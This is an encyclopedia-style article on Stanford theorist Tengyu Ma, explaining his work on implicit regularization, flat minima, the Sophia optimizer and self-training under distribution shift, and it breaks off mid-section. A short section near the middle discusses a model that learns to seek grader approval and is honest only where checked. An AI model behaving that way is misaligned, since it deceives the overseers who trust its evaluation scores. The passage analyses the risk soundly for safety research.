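# Tengyu Ma: deep learning theory, distribution shift and Voyage AI

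## Who Tengyu Ma is and the terms his work uses

Tengyu Ma is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on the theory of deep learning, the mathematical study of neural networks and the procedures that train them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training sets those parameters by fitting them to examples. Usually many different settings fit the examples equally well, and in much of his work Ma studies what determines how the trained network behaves on data outside those examples. He also co-founded Voyage AI, which makes models for document search, and is chief AI scientist at MongoDB, the database company that bought Voyage AI in February 2025.

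### Career

Ma earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then went to Princeton for graduate school. During his second year there, the Simons Foundation described his aim as developing efficient algorithms "with provable guarantees" for machine learning (*Tengyu Ma, B.S.*), a description that fits most of his later work. He defended his doctoral thesis on 12 October 2017, with the theorist Sanjeev Arora as his adviser (Princeton, 2017).

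Ma's thesis was on non-convex optimization. Training a model means lowering a number that measures its error, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible parameter settings. A convex landscape is shaped like a single bowl, so walking downhill leads to the bottom. A non-convex landscape may have many valleys of different depths, so the same walk can end in a shallow one. Neural networks have non-convex landscapes. Ma proved results for smaller non-convex problems, including sparse coding (describing each data point as a combination of a few building blocks) and matrix completion (filling the gaps in a table from the known entries). The thesis received an honorable mention for the Association for Computing Machinery's doctoral dissertation award, as Princeton reported in *Three Ph.D. theses win honors in networking, machine learning*.

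Ma joined the Stanford faculty in 2018. That year he shared the best paper award of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) for Li, Ma and Zhang's *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017). The paper proves that a standard training algorithm can favour simple solutions without an explicit constraint that requires them. Ma received a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists, in 2021. He co-founded Voyage AI in 2023, and Stanford's profile *Tengyu Ma* lists a partial leave from October 2023 to June 2024.

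He is both an assistant professor at Stanford, whose directory *Computer Science* still listed him in that post in July 2026, and chief AI scientist at MongoDB, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile *Tengyu Ma*. The MongoDB post is a scientific role outside the company's listed executive team. In May 2026, MongoDB's *Leadership* page placed the Voyage products under Pablo Stern-Plaza, the chief product officer for AI. A different Tengyu Ma, a computer vision researcher with a doctorate from Vanderbilt University, left Meta's research laboratory for the AI start-up AMI Labs in June 2026, according to the French Tech Journal's *Tengyu Ma*.

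Ma's known link to AI safety is through research, rather than public statements about AI risk or a post at a safety centre. Stanford's Center for AI Safety does not include him in *Our People*, its list of faculty, staff and students. One of his doctoral students, Luke Bailey, does work on the subject. Bailey, whom Ma advises with Tatsunori Hashimoto, began the doctorate on a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Bailey's stated aim, on the personal page *Luke Bailey*, is to make AI models "safer and more robust".

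### The basic terms, with cows and camels

Suppose a programmer wants a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. The programmer collects photographs with the right answer attached to each (the label). The training loss is the number that training lowers, and it measures the model's error on these photographs. For n photographs it is usually an average,

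(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's output and ℓ a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. A low training loss is not the goal in itself, since the programmer already knows the labels of these photographs. The goal is generalization: performing well on photographs that training did not use.

Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. The background then predicts the label as well as the animal's shape does. We can reduce each photograph to two numbers: s, which is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and b, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label y is +1 for cow and −1 for camel. The model computes a score w₁s + w₂b, where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights, and predicts "cow" when the score is positive.

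In the training photographs s and b both equal y, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)y. With squared error as the penalty, the training loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero for any of the infinitely many pairs of weights that add up to 1. The model is over-parameterized, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well. Large neural networks, with millions or billions of parameters, are also over-parameterized.

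The programmer then uses the classifier in a region where farmers keep cows on sandy ground and camels graze on grass. The setting where labels were available is the source domain, and the different setting where the model must work is the target domain. Here b equals −y, so the score becomes (w₁ − w₂)y. Three of the settings that fit the training data perfectly now part ways:

| Weight on shape (w₁) | Weight on background (w₂) | Training loss | Source domain | Target domain |
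|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all correct | all correct |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | all correct | score of zero, no answer |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | all correct | all wrong |

The background is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain, and nothing in the training data identifies it as spurious.

The pair of weights the programmer gets depends on the starting weights and the update rule, neither of which appears in the training loss. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In this example the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. Their difference, which determines the score in the target domain, therefore stays the same throughout training. If both weights start at zero, training ends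 with both at 0.5. If the weight on the background starts out larger than the other, the trained classifier gets every target photograph wrong.

Practitioners today seldom train a classifier from scratch. They begin with pretraining, in which a network learns from broad data, such as millions of varied images. They then fine-tune the network by adjusting it on a smaller task, such as telling cows from camels. A pretrained network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar lists. Words can have embeddings too. Ma's thesis included a mathematical model of text that explains why two training methods, word2vec and GloVe, both produce embeddings that differ in similar ways for analogous pairs of words. For example, subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen".

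A programmer can also leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its embedding, which is called a linear probe. In the toy classifier above, s and b are the embedding, and w₁ and w₂ are the probe. The probe can ignore the grass if one number in the embedding tracks shape and another tracks background, because some choice of weights will then use shape alone. If pretraining has blended the two into a single number, no choice of weights can separate them. Full fine-tuning could still separate them because it changes the embedding itself, but it may also damage a good embedding.

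### Two kinds of generalization

Ordinary generalization concerns new data of the same kind, here further photographs from the source domain. Statisticians can give guarantees for it. Take N candidate classifiers, fixed in advance, and n photographs drawn independently from the source domain. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error rate on new source photographs lies within

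√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

of its error rate on the n photographs already collected. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points. The reasoning is that of an opinion poll. A random sample resembles the population behind it, and the term ln N pays for the fact that the programmer picks a winner after looking at the sample.

This guarantee is useless for neural networks. A network with one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With the same 10,000 photographs, the formula gives a margin of about 33, but an error rate can never exceed 1. Large networks nonetheless often generalize well. A plausible explanation is that training reaches only some of the possible settings, while the formula counts all of them. Much of deep learning theory, including Ma's, is about which settings training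 reaches.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The formula above does not cover generalization under distribution shift because it contains nothing about the target domain, and the two-weight classifier shows that no refinement of it would help. All the settings in the table generalize perfectly in the ordinary sense, with no errors on any source photograph, old or new, but their error rates in the target domain range from zero to 100 percent. Collecting a million more source photographs would change nothing, because each would impose the same condition that the weights add up to 1. Holding some source photographs back as a test would not help either, because the classifier that relies wholly on background would pass.

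Real collections are less extreme. If 95 percent of the animals stand on their usual ground, the rule "grass means cow" has an error rate of 5 percent in the source domain, so using shape instead can lower the training error. But a programmer who is content with 95 percent accuracy may never notice that the model relies on the ground, and the same rule is wrong half the time when the ground is unrelated to the animal.

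Developers of AI systems face this problem when they test a model before release. A low failure rate on the test questions supports a prediction about more questions of the same kind, but a prediction about other questions also requires an assumption about how they relate to the test questions. The simplest assumption is that the two domains barely differ. If they share all but 3 percent of their probability, the error rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points. This bound is no help when cows have moved from grass to sand, because the two domains may not overlap at all. Useful theorems about distribution shift need a more specific assumption about what stays the same, and whether to believe a theorem's conclusion in a given case depends largely on whether one believes its assumption.

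### What a theorem delivers

Ma's survey chapter *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) illustrates the gap between what practitioners observe and what theorists can prove. In the worst case, finding the lowest point of a non-convex function is computationally intractable, even for a polynomial of degree 4. Yet engineers routinely train networks with far more complicated loss functions using methods like gradient descent, which rely only on the slope at the current point. The chapter presents a hypothesis that would explain this, which is that most local minima (the bottoms of valleys) of the loss functions people use in practice are about as low as the lowest point anywhere. Ma's proofs cover specific machine learning problems, not every loss function in use.

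A one-variable example shows how such proofs work. Suppose the task is to find a number u whose square is 1 by minimizing (u² − 1)², a non-convex polynomial of degree 4. Its slope, 4u(u² − 1), is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. The function has a peak at 0, and at −1 and 1 it equals zero, its lowest possible value. Both local minima are therefore global, and gradient descent with small steps finds a solution from any starting point other than 0. Matrix completion is a similar but much larger problem, in which the unknown is a table of numbers and only some entries of the target are known. Ma's thesis proved that all local minima are global there too. Such proofs need conditions on the data, typically that the known entries are a large enough random sample and that the information isn't concentrated in a few rows.

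When a theorem's conditions hold, its conclusion is certain, which no number of experiments could establish. The theorem is still true when the conditions fail, but it no longer applies. For example, a theorem may assume that the known entries of a film ratings table are a random sample, but they aren't, because people choose which films to watch. The gap between theory and practice is even wider for deep networks, because theorists often have to replace the network with one that has a single hidden layer, or with a product of two matrices, to prove anything about it.

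A single counterexample, even an artificial one, refutes a general claim, whereas a guarantee is useful only if it covers the case at hand. The two-weight classifier is far too simple to be a realistic model of vision, but it still disproves the claim that good performance in the source domain ensures good performance in the target domain.

Researchers still have to test positive results with experiments. They can check an assumption directly by measuring whether real data have the structure the theorem requires. They can also train a real network, vary the factor the theorem identifies, such as the size of the starting weights, and see whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Agreement supports the explanation, though another mechanism might produce the same change. If the prediction fails, some difference between the real network and the simplified model matters, and finding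 it often leads to the next theorem.

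## Implicit regularization and the Sophia optimizer

When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, a programmer can favor some of them by adding a penalty to the training loss. Training then minimizes L(θ) + λR(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the training loss, R penalizes an unwanted property such as large weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This is called explicit regularization. Implicit regularization is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss. The cow classifier's starting weights had this effect, and the update rule and the way the parameters enter the model can have it too.

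### Recovering a matrix without a rank penalty

The theorem that won the COLT award concerns matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. The unknown X* is a symmetric d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and its rank r is much smaller than d. Rank counts the independent patterns that make up a table: in a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row. Measurement i multiplies the entries of X* by known weights Aᵢ and adds up the products, which gives a number yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X*⟩. Li and colleagues write the guess as UUᵀ and minimize

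f(U) = (1/2m) · Σ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩)²

over m measurements. Someone who knew r could make U a narrow d × r matrix, which would rule out higher ranks from the start. Li and colleagues make it square, so UUᵀ can have any rank up to d. With d = 1,000, U has a million entries, while the number of measurements they need grows only like d·r², apart from logarithmic factors. Many choices of U therefore fit every measurement and still give the wrong matrix, and nothing in f penalizes rank.

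Gradient descent finds the right matrix anyway if it starts close to zero, at U₀ = αB, where α is a small number and B is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. After T steps, the squared error summed over all entries of the matrix is at most a constant times

α√d / κ²,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of X*. The bound depends on the size of the starting point and not on the number of parameters in U, so choosing α = 1/d⁵, for instance, makes the error negligible.

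The theorem's most important condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for every matrix of rank up to 4r, the average squared measurement match the sum of the squared entries to within a factor of 1 ± δ. The theorem needs δ to be smaller than a constant divided by κ³√r·log²d. Random Gaussian weights satisfy this with high probability once there are enough measurements. The step size η must be small compared with δ, and α can be at most of order 1/d. Training must stop after roughly κ·log(d/α)/η steps but before roughly 1/(η√(dκα)), and a smaller α makes this window longer.

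A case with two numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose U is diagonal with entries u₁ and u₂. Then UUᵀ is diagonal too, with entries w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and low rank just means that one of them is zero. Let the only measurement require

2w₁ + w₂ = 2.

Gradient descent applied directly to w, starting from zero, always moves in the direction (2, 1), so it ends at (0.8, 0.4), which uses both numbers. Gradient descent on u behaves differently. If e = 2 − 2w₁ − w₂ is the remaining shortfall and the loss is e²/2, each small step adds 4ηe·u₁ to u₁ and 2ηe·u₂ to u₂. Each coordinate grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth, and the rate for u₁ is twice the rate for u₂. By the time u₁ has grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1, u₂ has grown only tenfold, to about 0.1. The equation then holds and growth stops, with w near (0.995, 0.010). The effect depends on a small start:

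| Starting value of u₁ and u₂ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.781 |
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |

The full proof compares growth rates in a similar way. Li and colleagues split U into a signal, which lies in the directions that X* uses, and an error, which lies in the rest. Both can grow exponentially, but the signal grows faster, and training fits the measurements while the error is still tiny. U therefore stays close to rank r throughout. For low-rank matrices, the restricted isometry property makes the training loss a reliable measure of the true error. The theorem needs the loss to be reliable only on the matrices that training produces, so it avoids the counting argument that makes the standard guarantee useless for large networks. Li and colleagues extend the result to a network with one hidden layer whose units square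 their inputs, given Gaussian data and a slightly modified algorithm.

A sparse solution may be wrong. (0, 2) also satisfies the equation and is as sparse as (1, 0), so one measurement is not enough to distinguish them. The restricted isometry property rules out this ambiguity, but this toy problem does not satisfy it. Suppose w₁ is the classifier's weight on background, w₂ is its weight on shape, and the background registers twice as strongly as shape in the photographs. Training from a small start then puts nearly all the weight on the background, and the classifier fails on photographs of cows on sand.

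### Whether flat minima explain generalization

Rank is a natural measure of simplicity for a matrix but does not carry over directly to a deep network, for which flatness is a more general candidate. A minimum is flat if the training loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it. Ma and his co-authors usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the parameters. The trace is proportional to the average rise in loss after a small random nudge to the parameters at a minimum. The proposed explanation of generalization is that training leads to flat minima and that flat minima generalize.

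Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a version of the first part. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Damian and colleagues add fresh random noise of size σ to the labels at every step. They show that the algorithm then comes close to a stationary point, where the slope is nearly zero, of

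L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B,

where B is the batch size and R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian when the step size η is small. Noise thus has the effect of an explicit penalty on sharpness, and larger steps or smaller batches strengthen it. The proof assumes a smooth model, a limit on the step size, and a start near a setting that already fits the data. It does not guarantee the flattest minimum of all.

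In the two-number problem, R is 4w₁ + w₂, which equals 4 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 2). Label noise therefore moves the parameters towards (0, 2), whereas training without noise from a small start moves them towards (1, 0). The difference is due to the algorithm, since the equation and the parameters are the same in both cases.

Damian and colleagues also tested their theorem on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but did badly on new ones. One scored 76 percent on test images, and the other scored 48 percent because the researchers had first made it memorize random labels. Ordinary SGD would not have changed either network, since its gradients vanish once the loss is zero. With label noise, the first network reached the accuracy of normal SGD training and the second came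 within 1 percent of it. Test accuracy rose as sharpness fell.

The second part of the explanation does not always hold. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma trained networks with one hidden layer using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an algorithm designed to seek flat minima. They used 100 training examples. Each input was a list of d = 30 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two.

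| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

A bias term is an adjustable constant added to a hidden unit's input, and the two kinds of normalization rescale the hidden units' outputs. Without biases, the flattest solutions have a test error of order d/n for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. With biases, each hidden unit can respond to a single training example and no other input. The resulting network memorizes the 100 examples and outputs zero for the rest of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs, yet no solution is flatter. Another solution, with four active units, is exactly as flat and makes no errors, so flatness alone cannot distinguish the two.

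The layer normalization row is the most informative. Some solutions with minimal sharpness memorize the training data there too, but SAM found one that generalizes. Something other than low sharpness must explain this, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it. They prove the "no" entries by construction, while the last column reports experiments on one small task.

Evidence from larger models also counts against flatness as a general explanation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) examined mostly transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate (the size of the update steps) than with generalization. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution, so a developer worried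 about distribution shift can't rely on choosing the flattest model.

### Equal pretraining loss, different results on later tasks

Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text of the same kind is close to their training loss, which leaves little generalization gap to explain. But developers also want the models' internal features to be useful for later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), by Liu, Xie, Ma and colleagues, examines whether the pretraining loss determines how useful those features are.

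Ma and his co-authors generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, and trained models to fill in masked words until their loss was close to that minimum. In one experiment, on text from a random grammar, they compared three models using linear probes. The first was a transformer with 235 million parameters, trained normally. The second had the same design, but they added a training objective to spoil its features for later tasks while preserving its pretraining loss. The third was a hypothetical look-up table whose features are the correct probabilities for the missing word.

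| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss but the worst features. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off improved results on later tasks, as did using a larger model with the same loss.

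In these experiments, flatter minima went with better performance. On a third task, the normal model scored 55.7 percent and the spoiled one 50.2 percent, and the spoiled model's minimum was more than twice as sharp. Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD drifts towards flatter minima in this setting without artificial label noise. Text is never fully predictable, so the gradients remain noisy even at the lowest possible loss. However, the theorem covers plain SGD with very small steps, while the team trained its transformers with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models.

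Liu and colleagues also studied a language of matched brackets. A one-layer transformer can fill in a missing bracket by counting left and right brackets or by combining many random features, and both methods achieve zero loss. They proved that the flattest solution counts brackets and that its features transfer to strings with unmatched brackets, which is a real distribution shift. The result assumes that training has found the flattest solution. Most of the team's experiments, by contrast, tested later tasks on text from the same source as the pretraining text.

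### How Sophia works

Curvature also affects how fast training goes. In a valley that is steep in one direction and shallow in another, gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the shallow one. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so all parameters move by similar amounts. Progress is still slow in shallow directions, where the minimum may be far away. Liu, Li and colleagues designed Sophia with Ma for pretraining language models (*Sophia*, 2023). It uses curvature to set each parameter's step separately, and is meant to lower the loss sooner, not to find a flat minimum.

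At each step, Sophia does the following:

1. It computes the gradient on a batch of text and blends it into a running average, m, which smooths out noise.
2. Every 10 steps, it estimates the curvature along each parameter and blends the estimate into a second running average, h. Between updates it reuses the old value.
3. It divides m by γh, where γ is a tuning constant, and replaces any divisor that is negative or close to zero with a tiny positive number.
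4. It clips the result to lie between −1 and 1, multiplies it by the learning rate, and subtracts it from the parameter. (It also shrinks all the parameters slightly, as AdamW does.)

For example, two parameters might each be half a unit from the bottom of their valleys, the first with slope 8 and curvature 16 and the second with slope 0.1 and curvature 0.2. Gradient descent would move the first 80 times as far as the second. With γ = 1, Sophia's ratio of slope to curvature is 0.5 for both, so they approach the bottom at the same rate. If the curvature estimate for the second were an outdated 0.001, its ratio would jump to 100, but clipping would cut it to 1. This protection allows Sophia to estimate curvature only rarely, and the estimates add only about 5 percent to the average computation per step.

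Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia reached the same loss as Adam in half the steps, with about half the computation and time, on models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A saving of that size would matter because a large pretraining run costs millions of dollars.

### The retests

Later comparisons did not reproduce that advantage. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) gave each method 6, 12 or 24 hours of training time on a reference machine. It tested two older kinds of language model, BERT and T5, whereas the Sophia team had used GPT-style models. After 24 hours, T5 scored 39.5 with the baseline optimizer and 34.1 with Sophia on a test of following instructions. BERT scored 77.9 with the baseline and 72.3 with Sophia on one collection of language tasks, and 57.9 and 57.5 on another.

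Their main criticism concerned the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards zero over the course of a run. Much of the improvement comes near the end, so a baseline stopped partway looks worse than it would in a shorter run with its own complete schedule. Sophia showed no gains over a baseline that had finished its schedule.

Ma then co-wrote a larger test, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Sophia, and was published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers first tuned each optimizer separately for six combinations of model size and data. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. Next, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted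 with scale. They then fitted formulas to those values to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters.

The tuning showed that a common AdamW baseline was weak. Raising the learning rate alone in a widely copied recipe made a model of about 0.1 billion parameters train up to twice as fast, as large a gain as had been claimed for many new optimizers. Sophia offered no significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters. It did worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better as the model or the data grew.

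Sophia's designers had tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, so Wen and colleagues do not blame careless tuning for the original result. But the designers' software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it can use on properly shuffled text. The tuned baseline was therefore still slow. The benchmark did not test Sophia at 1.2 billion parameters, so the claim for the largest models has not had an equally careful retest.

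The best rivals, Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster training no longer led to better results on later tasks. After the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent across ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98 percent. Even so, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 trained it with a variant of Muon.

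In the benchmark, training loss also moved together with evaluation loss, which was measured on a separate collection of web text, whichever optimizer produced the model. The plot in Wen and colleagues' slides shows ten optimizers but not Sophia. This finding is consistent with the 2022 result, because evaluation loss measures the same skill as training loss, predicting text, whereas the 2022 experiments held that skill constant and tested what else the features could do. The 2022 models were also close to the lowest possible loss, unlike models trained on real text. In the benchmark's smaller models, accuracy on at least one later task closely followed the loss. Pretraining loss is therefore a useful guide in ordinary development, but models with the same loss can still perform differently on later tasks.

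### What equal scores leave open for AI safety

The spoiled transformer's designers deliberately gave it a weakness that barely showed in its pretraining loss. The example illustrates the risk of judging a model by its training loss.

A similar argument in AI safety concerns a model's aims. Suppose a developer rewards a model for answers that graders approve of. The model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to seek approval and be honest only where graders can check. These two models get the same score on questions that graders can check, just as the shape and background classifiers do in the source domain. The argument therefore depends on the biases of training, such as which model is simpler or easier for gradient descent to reach.

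Ma's results support the first half of this argument, that models with equal scores can behave differently elsewhere and that the algorithm helps determine which behaviour a developer gets. They do not support a confident answer to the question at the end. Li and colleagues could prove that training finds the right matrix because rank has an exact definition and they assumed that the right matrix had low rank. Honesty has no comparable definition, and nobody has shown that an honest model is simpler than an approval-seeking one in whatever sense is relevant to gradient descent. Even in the problem with two numbers, a small start and label noise lead to opposite answers, so the claim that training favours simple solutions does not yet predict which solution it will find. The bracket theorem comes closest to an answer because it covers a shift to unfamiliar inputs, but it applies to a one-layer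 network and assumes the flattest solution, which in other small networks can be pure memorization. These theorems give developers reason not to treat a good score as proof of good aims, but they do not yet show how likely bad aims are.

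## Self-training and fine-tuning under distribution shift

Labelled photographs from the target domain may be scarce, but unlabelled ones are often easy to collect. In self-training, a teacher model trained on the source domain predicts a label for each unlabelled photograph. A student model then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. The student is often more accurate than the teacher. This is puzzling, because the pseudo-labels add no new information about the true labels, and a large network could fit all of them, including the mistakes.

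### How a student can correct its teacher

Ma and three Stanford colleagues proposed an explanation for how a student model can correct the mistakes of the teacher model that labels its training data. If the student must also treat similar inputs alike, repeating those mistakes gives a higher training loss than correcting them. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem that covers deep networks, whereas earlier theory had mostly dealt with linear models.

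Two photographs are neighbours if small permitted edits, such as cropping or faint changes to the pixels, can turn both into the same image. The main assumption, expansion, is that any small set of photographs in a class has a noticeably larger set of neighbours in that class. If the set makes up a share p of the class, its neighbours must make up at least c·p, or the whole class if c·p exceeds 1. The theorem requires c to be greater than 3 only for sets whose share is at most a, the teacher's error rate in its worst class, and a must be below one third. Permitted edits must also rarely change a photograph's true class, where μ is the share of photographs for which some permitted edit does.

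The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often some permitted edit changes its answer. Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where c now stands for the expansion factor or 1/a, whichever is smaller. With a teacher error of 10 percent and c = 5, the student's error is at most 5 percent plus 2.5μ, provided that the teacher's error is no higher than 20 percent in any class.

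Counting the contradicted pseudo-labels shows where the 5 percent comes from. Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 cow photographs as camels, c is 5, and edits never turn a cow into a camel. A student that repeats all 100 mistakes must give the same wrong label to their neighbours to be consistent. There are at least 500 neighbours, and the teacher mislabelled at most 100 of them, so the student contradicts at least 400 correct pseudo-labels. A student that corrects every mistake would contradict only 100 pseudo-labels.

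More generally, a consistent student that keeps V of the mistakes contradicts at least 5V − 100 correct pseudo-labels, plus the 100 − V wrong ones that it corrects, which is at least 4V in total. This exceeds 100 when V is above 25, so a student that fits the pseudo-labels as well as the truth does can keep at most 25 old mistakes. By the same reasoning, it can add at most 25 new ones, for a maximum of 50 errors in 1,000. If c were only 3, the bound would equal the teacher's error and would not guarantee any improvement.

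### How realistic the assumptions are

The limit on the teacher's errors applies to each class separately, so a teacher with a low overall error can still violate it. If camels make up 5 percent of the photographs and the teacher labels every camel a cow, its overall error is only 5 percent, but the theorem does not apply. Self-training can still work when the condition fails. Wei and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits and applied it to digits on coloured backgrounds, where its accuracy was 57.3 percent. Training on pseudo-labels alone raised this to 60.7 percent, adding a penalty for inconsistency raised it to 79.8 percent, and the full method reached 93.8 percent. On photographs of house numbers, where the teacher started at 35.8 percent, the full method reached only 46.8 percent.

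The consistency requirement is strict, since a single permitted edit that changes the student's answer counts against it, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to such edits. Permitting stronger edits involves a trade-off. They give each photograph more neighbours, which raises c, but edits that are too strong turn a photograph of one class into one of another, which raises μ.

Expansion is the hardest assumption to check because it describes the whole population of possible images. In any real collection, photographs lie so far apart that almost none are neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator, as a stand-in for the population. Their classifier mislabelled 6.26 percent of the generated images, and about 20 percent of the images they examined had a mislabelled neighbour, which gives an expansion factor of about 3.2. Even if that factor held for every small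 set of images, the theorem could not guarantee an error below 5.7 percent. In the experiment, self-training reduced the error to 4.31 percent. The check is encouraging, but it tests only one set of mistakes in artificial images, and the assumption must hold for every small set.

### Adapting in small steps

The theorem allows the teacher to come from a different domain, but the teacher must still be right most of the time in the new one. A large shift can break this condition. For example, two classes might form tight clusters on opposite sides of a circle, with a straight boundary between them. If the clusters rotate by 120 degrees, the old boundary gives every example the wrong label. Self-training then preserves the error, because the reversed labels still separate the clusters perfectly. If the clusters instead rotate by 30 degrees at a time, the old boundary labels them correctly at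 each step, and the student can realign it before the next rotation.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a guarantee for this step-by-step method. They considered linear classifiers whose weights have length at most R, which makes 1/R the margin, the distance that training tries to keep between examples and the boundary. Each class's examples may move by at most ρ from one domain to the next, where ρ is smaller than the margin, and the proportions of the classes stay fixed. After one round of self-training on n unlabelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

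new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n.

The loss here lies between 0 and 1 and penalizes examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. α* is the lowest loss any permitted classifier could reach in the new domain, and B is an upper bound on the typical size of the examples.

If examples move by half the margin at each step, the first term multiplies the loss by 4 each time, so an initial loss of 0.01 percent could reach about 10 percent after five steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss does grow exponentially, so a better analysis could not rule out this growth without further assumptions. They also gave an example with two small shifts in which a classifier that is perfect on the source domain gets every target example wrong, even after self-training directly on the target domain.

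Their experiments went much better than the worst case. One used handwritten digits, upright in the source domain and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in the target domain. The other classified students by gender from American high school portraits, with photographs from 1905 to 1935 as the source domain and 1969 to 1973 as the target.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, unchanged | 31.9% | 75.3% |
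| Self-training on the target domain only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training in order, step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third method also used the intermediate images, so much of the gain comes from the order in which the model was trained on them. The steps also have to be small for each image. When the researchers replaced the intermediate angles with a changing mixture of upright and fully rotated digits, accuracy fell to 33.5 percent.

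Spurious features need a different analysis, because the shift can be large while another feature still predicts the label. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied a linear classifier that trains on unlabelled target data to make its own predictions more confident. In the target domain the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, so it adds random noise to the classifier's score. When the classifier is already confident about an example, this noise lowers confidence on average, so training reduces the feature's weight. Training increases the weight for examples with scores near zero, because noise pushes those scores away from zero and so raises confidence.

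Whether self-training helps depends on the starting classifier. Chen and colleagues proved that self-training shrinks the weight on the spurious feature to nearly zero if the classes are well separated and the starting classifier is reasonably accurate in the target domain and does not rely too heavily on that feature. In a test with coloured digits, colour matched the label 95 percent of the time in the source domain, and self-training raised target accuracy from 82 to 91 percent. When colour matched 97 percent of the time, the starting classifier was worse, and self-training lowered its accuracy from 72 to 67 percent.

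### Why fine-tuning can damage good features

Training can harm performance in the target domain even when the labels are correct. A developer who adapts a pretrained image classifier usually replaces its output layer, called the head, with a new one with random weights. Full fine-tuning then adjusts both the head and the pretrained features, while a linear probe adjusts only the head.

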